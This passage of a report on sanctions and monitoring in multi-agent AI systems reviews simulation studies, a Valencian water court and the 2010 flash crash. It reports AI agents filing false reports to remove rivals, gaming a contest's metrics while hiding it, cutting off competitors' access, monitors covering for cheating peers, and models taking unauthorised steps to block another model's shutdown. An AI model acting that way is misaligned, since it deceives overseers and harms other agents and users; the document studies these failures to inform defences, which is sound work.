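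Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties in Study 3 and kept committing crimes. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The earlier condition for deterrence assumes that the fine *F* is a loss to the offender, but for Anchor it may have been closer to a gain.

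The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts. In Study 2, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when witnesses could prove a crime, and 9 when the record could. Study 3 shows a similar difference between the two kinds of proof. The counts are small and differed a lot between runs. The prompts also stated how likely a report was to succeed, so this warning may have mattered as much as the proof. Still, the results are a reason not to conclude from Anchor that penalties never work on AI agents.

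The penalties were also too weak to deter an agent that weighed them against its gains. Intimidation, the most common crime, gained an agent 80 points of Influence, and it lost 210 if a report against it was proven. With about a third of crimes reported, Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the expected penalty at 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38% of offences with the record, or 78% with witnesses.

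Anchor stayed in the town however often it was caught, so the studies did not test graduated sanctions that end in expulsion. In Study 3, 31% of crimes led to a proven report with the signed record and 14% with witnesses. If the town had expelled agents at their third proven report, an agent like Anchor would, by a rough estimate, have committed 10 crimes before its expulsion with the record and 22 with witnesses. Anchor committed an average of 23 crimes per run, so with witnesses the expulsion would have come near the end of the run.

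Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the protocol that keeps the signed record, and all three researchers designed the system that blocks actions, so they have an interest in the result. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. They acknowledge that an ordinary central log and a simple filter could have done the same job in these three studies, as long as whoever ran them was honest. The evidence comes from one model and largely from one offender, and most of the crimes were intimidation, not theft, so it applies more to persistent rule-breakers in general than to agents that take too much.

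### A ladder in a market of agents

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested graduated penalties. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade and then keep the goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added programs that cheated in every trade, bringing the total of these programs to 16 by the end.

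An automatic regulator responded to frequent cheating with a warning, then three increasing fines, then a three-round suspension. Agents moved back down this scale of penalties after two clean rounds. The table compares this arrangement with five of the others by the average total benefit to an honest agent.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
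|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees both sides deliver | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Warning, fines, suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| No enforcement | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator did best. When both agents handed a trade over to it, it blocked them from cheating. The ladder of penalties made no difference at first, but it kept honest agents' earnings steady as cheating programs arrived, while earnings without enforcement fell by 11%. The cheating programs followed fixed instructions, so a fine could not have changed their behaviour. The ladder probably helped by suspending them, or by discouraging other agents from copying them.

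Letting agents pay to punish one another produced the worst result. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because a market in which nobody punished should have done about as well as the one with no enforcement, and this one did much worse even before the cheats arrived. They ran each arrangement only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the ranking is consistent with the CoordX World finding that preventing an offence works better than penalising it, and it comes from a different model and team.

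### Choosing a response

These experiments suggest that the best response depends on whether the offender will change its behaviour and whether the group can undo the harm.

| Response | Must the offender cooperate or care? | What happens to the resource | What the group needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes | Nothing comes back | An offender that keeps its promises |
| Fine | Yes, unless it leaves the offender unable to take more | Comes back only if the fine restores what was taken | A penalty larger than the expected gain |
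| Restitution | No | Comes back | Quick detection and a catch that still exists |
| Exclusion | No, once it takes effect | Nothing comes back, but the taking stops | A way to keep the offender from returning |
| Blocking in advance | No | The offender never takes it | A rule that software can check before the act |

When a server can refuse requests that exceed an agent's quota, blocking them is stricter towards persistent offenders than graduated penalties are, and gentler towards honest agents. The main argument for a mild first penalty is that honest users sometimes break a rule by accident. With blocking, an honest agent that miscounted loses only that request, and it needs no warning and gets no record.

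Blocking works only for acts someone has thought to prohibit. In one of the Study 1 towns, Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a small number of each crime and blocked the rest. When the agents reached the limit on intimidation, they switched to punching. Software that recognises forbidden actions also can't tell whether a permitted message is misleading, or whether an agent needed the computing time it requested. Blocking may also interfere with useful work, which the researchers did not measure.

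A ladder of penalties is still useful for rules like these, which require judgement after the fact, and for agents that respond to it. The other nine agents in CoordX World are weak evidence that some agents do respond. For agents like Anchor or Luke, the lower rungs mostly delay the exclusion that stops them. Adding restitution to every rung would reduce the harm from that delay, since the group would recover what it caught the agent taking even if the warning had no effect.

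An agent's instructions heavily influence what kind of agent the group is dealing with. When Rehm asked agents to vote on their own removal from a lake that could not feed everyone, 91% of votes were in favour if the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% were if it included one about self-interest. A penalty that restrains an agent under one prompt may do nothing under another, and the other users usually can't see the agent's prompt.

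Anchor's crimes came largely from a profile that somebody wrote, and an operator can see and change that profile. An operator who loses money or access each time an agent offends has a reason to rewrite it, even if the agent has no reason to behave differently. None of these experiments included an operator who could do that, so they don't show how well penalties would work on the people behind the agents.

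## False reports, retaliation and dishonest enforcers

Operators lose when a group penalises their agents, and they may gain when it penalises a competitor's. Agents may therefore compete for influence over a group's decisions to fine or exclude members.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a Claude model, each instructed to rewrite the same program in a different language and initially unaware of the others. In many runs, one agent ended the resulting conflict by cutting off the others' access. In several runs with a newer model, the agents instead agreed to a contest over which version performed best. In one of these, the eventual winner had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour its own language, and took care not to be "seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and gave up their own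 assignments.

### Removing competitors by reporting them

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when agents can have one another removed. Half the agents in each group were meant to follow the rules and half were misaligned. The researchers used three settings:

- Between 16 and 64 agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users.
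- Pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer.
- Between 4 and 20 agents fished from a shared lake.

The rules prohibited deceptive advertising, harmful answers and overfishing, among other things. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and any agent could report any other. At first, the software removed every reported agent without checking whether the report was true.

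Some of the misaligned agents had extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They broke more rules than the good agents. In the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports, and the software removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, most of these agents' reports were accurate, and the software removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with another base model.

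Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports, but some wrote in their reasoning that reporting could eliminate competitors. In the chatbot setting, every agent's prompt included a reminder to consider its leaderboard position and whether its last opponent had broken a rule. This reminder may have encouraged reports, though good and bad agents both received it.

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference between the settings to incentives. When 16 advertisers share 64 votes, removing eight of them raises the average from four votes to eight, whether or not the removed agents were honest. In the fishery, the benefit depends on which competitor is removed. The lake can produce at most 225 fish a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents, but one agent can take up to 100. Removing an agent that takes 100 saves about nine times as many fish as removing one that takes its fair share. Even a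 selfish agent therefore has good reason to report the worst overfishers and leave restrained ones alone.

Agents in the fishery have less incentive to lie, but removing a restrained agent still leaves a few more fish for the others. The weaker incentive also offers little protection against agents that don't weigh the consequences. Ye and Steinhardt prompted some ordinary models to win by any means, without mentioning false reports. In the fishery, these agents filed false reports far more often than the specially trained ones, and most of the population was gone within three rounds.

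### Graduated penalties for accusers

Ye and Steinhardt next had a small language model check every report. The model reviewed the accused agent's visible actions over the last three rounds and removed the agent only for a clear violation. This helped, but an agent whose report was rejected could file another in the next round without penalty. They also tried removing the accuser whenever the model rejected a report. This quickly eliminated persistent liars, but it also eliminated honest agents that made a mistake or whose reports the model wrongly rejected.

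Their most consistent design gives each agent a reliability score. If checks have confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f* of them, its score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

A new agent starts at 2/3. Each confirmed report adds 1 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The first rejected report adds 3 to the bottom, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

When an agent reports another, the software adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused. It runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3. If the check finds a violation, the software removes the accused and credits each agent whose report contributed to the total. If not, the accused stays and the software adds a rejected report to each of those reporters' records. The total then returns to zero.

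The table shows how quickly an agent loses influence if all its reports so far have been false.

| Rejected reports | Score | Reports at this score needed to trigger a check | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 7 | 36 |

A simpler version gave confirmed and rejected reports equal weight. An agent could then keep its starting score indefinitely by filing two accurate reports for every false one, so 10 of its first 30 reports could be false. With the growing penalty, it can file only 2 false reports in 30, or 9 in 300, without ending below its starting score.

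These sanctions for accusers are graduated. The penalty grows with repeated false reports but never removes the agent that filed them. That agent can go on advertising or fishing and loses only its influence over what happens to others. The software removes accused agents for their first confirmed violation, without trying lighter penalties first. Ye and Steinhardt suggest restricted access or temporary suspension as alternatives, but did not test them.

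The next table compares the five arrangements by how well they distinguished good agents from bad ones. A value of 1 means the arrangement did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns of results are for the specially trained agents, and the last three are for agents explicitly prompted to misuse reports.

| Response to a report | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Marketing, prompted | Chatbots, prompted | Fishery, prompted |
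|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove accusers who are wrong | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Score with equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Score with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing accusers worked best against agents that lied constantly, but did worse than chance with the specially trained chatbots. The score with growing penalties was more dependable and ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and agent type that Ye and Steinhardt tested. When their best design and the original rule removed the same share of bad agents, the best design wrongly removed half the share of good agents that the original rule did. It also often needed less checking, because reports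 from discredited agents seldom triggered a check.

The score depends on agents keeping their identities. Ye and Steinhardt's populations admitted no newcomers, but where agents can easily take new names, one with three rejected reports could return with a score of 0.67 instead of 0.10. A lower starting score would prevent this, but an honest newcomer could then no longer trigger a check by itself. The checker is another weak point, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that tried to deceive it.

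### What a false accusation should cost

Suppose an accuser gains *b* if a false accusation succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. If it succeeds with probability *q*, lying pays when

*qb* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

A large enough *L* would stop the lying, but honest accusers also lose *L* when the court wrongly rejects their accusations. They usually have less to gain than liars do, because the benefit of stopping a real offender is spread across the group.

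Suppose a liar gains 5 from a successful false accusation, an honest user gains 1 from a successful accurate one, and the group penalizes anyone whose accusation the court rejects. If the court upholds 80% of accurate accusations and 10% of false ones, any penalty between about 0.6 and 4 deters the liar without discouraging the honest user. If it upholds 60% of accurate accusations and 50% of false ones, deterring the liar takes a penalty above 5, but any penalty above 1.5 discourages the honest user. No single penalty does both, so the group has to improve the court or, as Ye and Steinhardt do, treat repeated errors differently from occasional ones.

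*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "bounty pool" to encourage agents to report collusion. In fifteenth-century Castellón, the accuser similarly received a third of the fine. A bounty gives honest users more reason to report, but it also rewards liars whose accusations succeed. With the less accurate court in the example, no penalty could both deter the liar and keep the honest user reporting unless the bounty exceeded 7.

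Fines at Castellón were so low that the accuser's share of them probably motivated few false accusations. Grudges, such as the feud between two families there, may have been a stronger motive.

At Valencia's water court, accusers must make their case in public, and according to a visitors' guide from the hotel chain Barceló, the hearing may also involve witnesses or a site inspection. Neighbours who know the canal can hear the case, and a farmer who lied would have to go on living among them. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments saw a list of those removed, but not who had reported them or why.

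### Retaliation against agents that report

Keeping accusers' names secret makes revenge harder. In experiments, people who were fined often retaliated when they could identify the person responsible, and AI agents may do the same. Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted the crimes that offenders committed against agents that had successfully reported them in CoordX World, the simulated town where one agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. In Study 2, they counted 28 such crimes when witnesses provided the evidence and 33 when a signed record did, with 25 of those 33 in a single run. The corresponding counts in Study 3 were 15 and 17.

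Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe this as retribution, but the numbers don't clearly show it. These crimes made up between 10% and 14% of the total in each condition. Anchor had nine possible victims, so if it had chosen at random, each would have been the target of about 11% of its crimes. Some may still have been retaliation, since the count includes only crimes that came after a successful report.

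The agents in Teo's game showed almost no sign of retaliating, but they punished one another anonymously, so they could not have known whom to punish in return. It is therefore still uncertain whether agents retaliate against accusers they can identify. Even without retaliation, an agent that reports an offender may continue to be harmed by that offender if the penalty leaves it free to reoffend.

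### When the enforcer cheats

All these arrangements depend on whoever runs the checks. In Study 4 of CoordX World, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C, made up of Anchor and three other agents, ran the platform. Its software blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report.

No agent committed a crime in the five runs in which C was honest. In five other runs, the researchers programmed C to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence, and falsely accused a randomly chosen agent from another organisation every four simulated hours. C's agents committed 71 crimes. The platform upheld none of the 42 complaints about them but all 55 of C's false reports.

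Anchor committed all 71 crimes, including 39 against agents in its own organisation, and 15 of the complaints came from C's own agents. The operator acted dishonestly without the agents' agreement.

In another ten runs, each organisation kept its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it, and a report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused agent's found the crime in their records. C cheated in half of these runs. Its software approved 79 attempted crimes by its own agents, but the other two organisations rejected every one. None of the 55 false reports succeeded, and no crimes occurred in any of the ten runs.

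These outcomes largely follow from the experiment's rules, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues treated them as checks that the setup worked. The shared record did no better than an honest central host, but its advantage is that nobody has to know in advance whether the host is honest.

Only one organisation, C, ever cheated, and only in a limited way. Under the study's rules, two dishonest organisations could apparently agree to convict an innocent agent from the third. A single dishonest organisation could also stop its competitors from acting at all, since every action needed its approval, but C never tried this.

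Valencia's court has a similar safeguard, since no syndic helps judge a case from his own canal. But the farmers there can also vote out a dishonest syndic.

The agents in Study 4 did much less to protect themselves. They did not try to retaliate, and none proposed removing one of C's agents, although they could have. The honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though no complaint ever succeeded. One likely reason is that their prompt said the software refused crimes and the record would prove any crime they reported. This was false when C cheated, and there were no public hearings where they could have noticed that every verdict favoured the same side.

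### Monitors that protect the agents they watch

A monitor can also undermine enforcement by staying silent. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) gave teams of AI agents programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. In some teams, a scripted teammate admitted that it had cheated. Two Claude models mentioned this in 87% to 97% of their final reports to the user, while the other five models did so in 0% to 20%. Telling the agents that a human auditor would read the team's chat barely changed the overall rate, which was 31% with the warning and 29% without it.

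Loyalty was not the only reason agents stayed silent. One of the five models never read the teammate's message, so it had nothing to report. Most agents running on the other four had cheated as well, whereas the Claude agents never did. An agent that has broken the same rule has a reason not to draw attention to it, as does a guard who steals water. The teammate's message also affected whether agents cheated. Among agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% cheated when the teammate was silent, 98% when it admitted cheating and 45% when it said that it had followed the instructions. If agents are this sensitive to what they hear about others, false reports of widespread cheating could encourage real cheating.

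Training can change how often agents report. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards that agents earned collectively. Early in training, an agent reported problems to the evaluations team in 77% of test runs, but that share later fell to between 0% and 3%. In another test, at least 99% of agents refused throughout training to sign a doctored safety report, but the share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40% before recovering. A model that refuses to take part in wrongdoing may therefore not be a reliable monitor.

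Some models go further and protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that all eight models tested took unauthorised steps to keep another model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to. They did this more often when the other model had previously been cooperative, but sometimes protected uncooperative models too.

Models may also favor agents from their own model family. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how often models comforted, helped or shared resources with other agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for agents from their own family, while Grok 4.3 did less. Cassel and colleagues warn that concern for another agent's welfare could give a monitor a motive to shield that agent, but they note that nobody has established such a link in current models.

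The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 show how failure to report misconduct can spread through a group. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. He suggests that the agents that found the shared message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them poor monitors from the start. He recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

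That should make the monitor and the agent it watches less likely to fail in the same way. But if the monitor works for a competing company, it may gain from a false report, as the advertisers did in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment. A group could use such a monitor to find suspected violations and leave the verdict to someone who gains nothing from the penalty.

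## When taking is faster than enforcement

An impartial verdict takes time, and an agent can keep taking from the commons while the group waits. In the simulated lake described earlier, a one-month delay can determine whether the fishery survives.

The fish left in the lake double each month, up to 100 tons. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and a fifth takes 30. The remaining 30 tons double to 60. If the agents try to take the same amounts the next month, 70 tons in total, they empty the lake. If the group gives two warnings before excluding anyone, the lake would already be empty when it gave the second.

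Excluding the fifth agent after the first month would also be too late, unless the other four fished less. If they kept taking 10 tons each, they would leave 20 of the 60 tons. The remaining fish would double to 40 tons, and the four would take all of it the next month.

Returning the extra 20 tons at once works much better. It leaves 50 tons in the lake, which double to 100. If the fifth agent returns the 20 tons a month later, the lake holds only 80, because the missing fish did not double in the meantime. Even if all five agents then kept to 10 tons each, the fish would run out in the fourth month. This may partly explain why delayed restitution worked less well in *Restitution Over Deterrence*.

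The group can safely give warnings in this lake only when the excess is small. Suppose the fifth agent takes *e* tons too much every month until the group excludes it on its *k*th offence. By the start of the next month, the lake is short by (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2)*e* tons. The other four can then keep taking 10 tons each only if at least 80 tons remain, so the shortage can't exceed 20 tons.

| Warnings before exclusion | Largest monthly excess the lake can survive |
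|---|---|
| None | 10 tons |
| One | 3.3 tons |
| Two | 1.4 tons |
| Three | 0.7 tons |

Groups that acted early also survived more often in Rehm's experiments, where agents shared a lake that might not feed them all and could vote to remove members. All seven groups that first removed someone in the first three rounds lasted the full game without anyone starving, compared with only one of the six that waited until about halfway or later. Rehm cautions that groups able to act early may have been healthier to begin with.

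### How long enforcers have

An agent that amasses resources creates a different deadline, because it may eventually control too much for the others to punish it. Suppose it starts with 1% of the resources, and the others can't punish it once it has more than 25%. It reaches 25% after about 4.6 doublings. Enforcers therefore have about 32 days if its share doubles every week, and less than five days if it doubles every day.

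More generally, let *a* be the agent's starting share, *z* the share above which the group can't punish it, and *D* the time its share takes to double. The enforcement window is then *D* log₂(*z*/*a*). If the ladder has *R* rungs, and each takes a time *T* from the offence to the penalty, the group finishes in time only if

*RT* < *D* log₂(*z*/*a*).

The table applies this to a ladder with four rungs. The figures are illustrations, not estimates of how fast real agents grow.

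| Agent's share doubles every | Enforcement window | Longest time per rung |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 139 days | 35 days |
| 7 days | 32 days | 8 days |
| Day | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| Hour | 4.6 hours | 70 minutes |

A court that sits once a week, like Valencia's, could apply four levels of sanctions in 28 days, just in time to stop an agent that doubles its take every week. A fifth level would come too late. An agent that doubles its take every day could be impossible to stop by the first hearing.

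The time needed to impose each sanction includes the wait until the group catches the agent. If the agent breaks a rule once a day and the group notices three violations in ten, that wait averages 3.3 days per sanction, and the time to decide on the sanction is added to it.

Raising the limit from 25% to 50%, or noticing the agent at half its starting share, adds only one doubling to the window. Slowing the agent's growth helps far more. If the servers cap the growth of each agent's share at 10% a week, an agent takes about 34 weeks to go from 1% to 25%.

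The formula also assumes that the milder sanctions don't slow the agent down, which is true of warnings but not of every penalty. If each penalty halved the agent's share and came at least once every time the share doubled, the share would never rise far above its starting level.

### Half a second in May 2010

Financial markets have had to deal with programs that act faster than people can judge them. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American share prices fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion, before recovering much of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated this "flash crash". The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the resulting documents.

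CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the regulators' staff found two shortages of buyers. The first occurred when a large investor used an automated order to sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The selling then spread to individual shares, where buyers also ran short.

Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, described the worst moment to Congress (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Some traders had placed stop orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. One, for 150 contracts, pushed the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25. That triggered another at 1,059, which pushed the price to 1,056. Altogether, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second.

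The exchange's software was set to pause trading when stop orders threatened to move this price by more than 6 points. It stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds, during which traders could still place most kinds of order and change or cancel existing ones. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling for minutes. Duffy credited the pause with helping the futures recover. He had an interest in saying so, but the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel of mostly academics and former regulators, also concluded that the pause had worked. The evidence is less conclusive than the timing suggests, because futures had more willing buyers than most individual shares, and by Duffy's account some of those buyers were already returning when the price reached its low.

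Exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since the late 1980s, but the Dow's fall of just under 10% did not trigger a halt, which required a fall of 20% at that time of day. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares on its own. Duffy said this made matters worse, because orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. A group of AI agents could have the same problem if one server froze an agent's account and the agent moved its jobs to another server.

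The crash is a test of response speed rather than punishment. Duffy's staff found no mistaken trades or suspicious strategies in the futures market, so even an instant search for offenders there would not have stopped the fall.

### From a pause to a new rule

The futures exchange could respond within seconds because its rule was already in place. Writing rules for individual shares took much longer, as the dates in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* show.

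| Time after the crash | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 month | The SEC approves trial five-minute pauses for shares in the S&P 500 index |
| 13 months | The trial covers all the main listed shares |
| 25 months | The SEC approves price bands to replace these pauses |
| 35 months | Price bands begin for larger companies |

The first single-stock circuit breakers paused trading in a share when its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, but the trade that set off the pause had already gone through. The price bands that replaced them block trades too far above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price doesn't move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

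The SEC also approved lower thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% now stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% stops it until the next day. These steps resemble graduated sanctions, but they respond only to the size of the fall, so nobody has to find an offender first.

The advisory committee doubted that five seconds would always be enough. During the crash, many firms' trading programs had shut down until senior staff could check and restart them, which takes longer than five seconds. If alarming news caused a future fall, only the programs still running might be there to react when trading resumed. The committee therefore suggested a second, longer pause if the first fails to bring buyers back.

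### Halting first and judging later

The *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" in markets where computers trade at high speed. Similarly, software in a computing cluster could freeze an agent's allocation when it grew faster than a set rate, and people would decide afterwards whether the agent had broken a rule. Until then, the agent could keep using what it already had, with no offence on its record.

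Acting before the verdict makes sense when a mistake does little harm. Suppose an agent that is grabbing resources would do 50 units of damage before a slow judgement could stop it, while a short halt does 1 unit of damage to an honest agent. Halting on every alarm is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 51 is genuine. Permanent exclusion, which does 200 units of damage to an honest agent in the earlier example, would be worthwhile only if more than four in five alarms were genuine.

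But markets have had many unnecessary halts. Mistaken trades set off some of the early five-minute pauses, and the advisory committee noted that trading could not resume early even if willing buyers or sellers had returned.

Safeguards can also set one another off. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, measures meant to prevent a crash kept many shares from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened on 24 August 2015. Funds that held those shares fell rapidly, which led to 1,278 trading halts. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traces the pauses in these funds to a surge in trading and a shortage of people willing to take the other side, so the halts weren't simply false alarms.

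On 3 June 2024, the New York Stock Exchange mistakenly halted trading in about 40 stocks (Doherty and Reinicke, 2024). Faulty price bands caused the error, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and the problem took more than an hour to resolve. Meanwhile, some trades went through at absurd prices, including one that showed a 99% fall in Berkshire Hathaway's share price.

A halt that should last five minutes can therefore last much longer when the software behind it fails. For an AI agent with a noon deadline, an hour-long halt may be as bad as exclusion. Competitors could also set off halts on purpose, as some agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments used false reports to remove rivals. A halt also doesn't return what an agent has already taken, so the lake in the first example would still need restitution.

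### Rules that age quickly

Valencia's irrigators have been revising their written rules since 1435. They could afford to learn over generations because canals and crops changed slowly.

AI agents change much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

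At that rate, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two, the shortest time between elections for a Valencian syndic. It would grow more than 800-fold in the 35 months between the flash crash and the first price bands.

This doubling time can't serve as *D* in the formula for the enforcement window. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent can work on its own. The time horizon also doesn't measure how fast an agent acquires resources. The doubling time is more useful as a rough guide to how soon a rule may apply to agents it wasn't designed for. For example, a group might let agents work unsupervised on any task that would take a person less than a day, because agents usually fail at harder tasks. Within months, the same rule could leave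 much more capable agents unsupervised.

The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. It is less clear how well the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's agents could do in practice, and the gap was widening. But even if practical abilities doubled only once a year, they would grow more than sevenfold in 35 months.

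Rules can be written so that they need less revision. The first rules for market-wide trading halts, introduced after the 1987 crash, stopped trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. As share prices rose, a 250-point fall became less serious. After trading was first halted under these rules, in October 1997, the exchanges switched to percentages. Similarly, a limit of 5% of a computing cluster will probably stay suitable for longer than a limit of 1,000 calls an hour.

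AI agents can also draft rules in a single round, but the group still has to agree on good ones. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, 2.5% of groups lasted the full game without anyone starving. Letting one agent pass rules without a vote raised this to 15%, though the difference could be due to chance. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised it to 27.5%. In 10 of the 11 groups that succeeded with the reserve, all five agents survived. The reserve covered shortfalls that would otherwise have starved someone, so these groups did not have to decide who should go.

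### When AI monitors keep pace

Enforcers can use faster AI too. The formula for the enforcement window depends only on the ratio of *T* to *D*, so if agents grow ten times faster and each penalty also arrives ten times sooner, the ladder still works in time. This is realistic when software can settle the case, for example by comparing a log with a quota.

AI monitoring is less realistic when the case requires judgement, such as whether an agent needed all the computing time it requested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November tests, which included some tasks of this kind. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI monitors may improve faster at measuring use than at deciding whether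 it was justified, although neither task is the same as monitoring.

A monitor can also fall behind because nobody has updated it. On METR's trend, a monitor built on a model 3.6 months older than the agent's can handle tasks about half as long as the agent can. That gap may not matter for enforcing a quota, because adding up an agent's use is much easier than doing its work. It matters more if the agent spreads a scheme over many steps that each look harmless.

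People are the other source of delay. Suppose each rung takes six days, five for software to investigate and one for a person to approve the penalty. Four rungs take 24 days, which is fast enough to stop an agent whose share doubles weekly. If the agent and the software both become ten times faster but the person doesn't, the time available to stop the agent shrinks to just over three days, while the four rungs still take six. Freezing the agent's allocation at the first alarm gives the person time to decide, because the share stops doubling. But an honest agent frozen by a false alarm has to wait a day for a decision, and the faster its competitors grow, the further it falls behind.

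## Large numbers, copied agents and unequal strength

A human can easily review one frozen agent a day, but AI agents could number in the thousands or millions. Unlike in a village, many of them would also be copies of the same model, and a few operators would probably control far more agents and resources than the rest. Each of these differences makes it harder for agents to police one another.

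### Watching a large population

Inspection itself can keep up with growth. If every agent inspects one other agent a day and a schedule spreads the inspections evenly, each agent gets one inspection a day whether the population is ten or a million. If each agent gets *m* independent inspections, and each has a chance *q* of finding a violation, the detection probability is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ,

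which doesn't depend on the number of agents. A fixed team of guards, by contrast, covers half as large a share of the population each time it doubles. The schedule matters too. If agents picked their targets at random, about 37% of a large population would get no inspection on a given day.

Inspectors have more difficulty staying familiar with individual agents in a large population. If inspectors take turns, the same inspector returns to the same agent every nine days in a group of ten, but only every 27 years in a population of 10,000. Without a shared record, an inspector who catches an agent in the larger population knows nothing about its past and treats every offence as the first, so the penalties never rise.

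Agents must be able to trust a shared record, and agreeing on disputed facts takes more work as the population grows. Suppose 1% of agents break a rule each day. A group of 100 would have one case a day to discuss, while a population of 10,000 would have 100. If every agent in the larger population reviewed every case, that would take a million reviews a day.

Large groups can also weaken each agent's reason for restraint. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a game, telling it to favour either the group or itself, then had it turn the description into a short program. The programs played in place of the models, which made groups of up to 256 feasible. The models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games.

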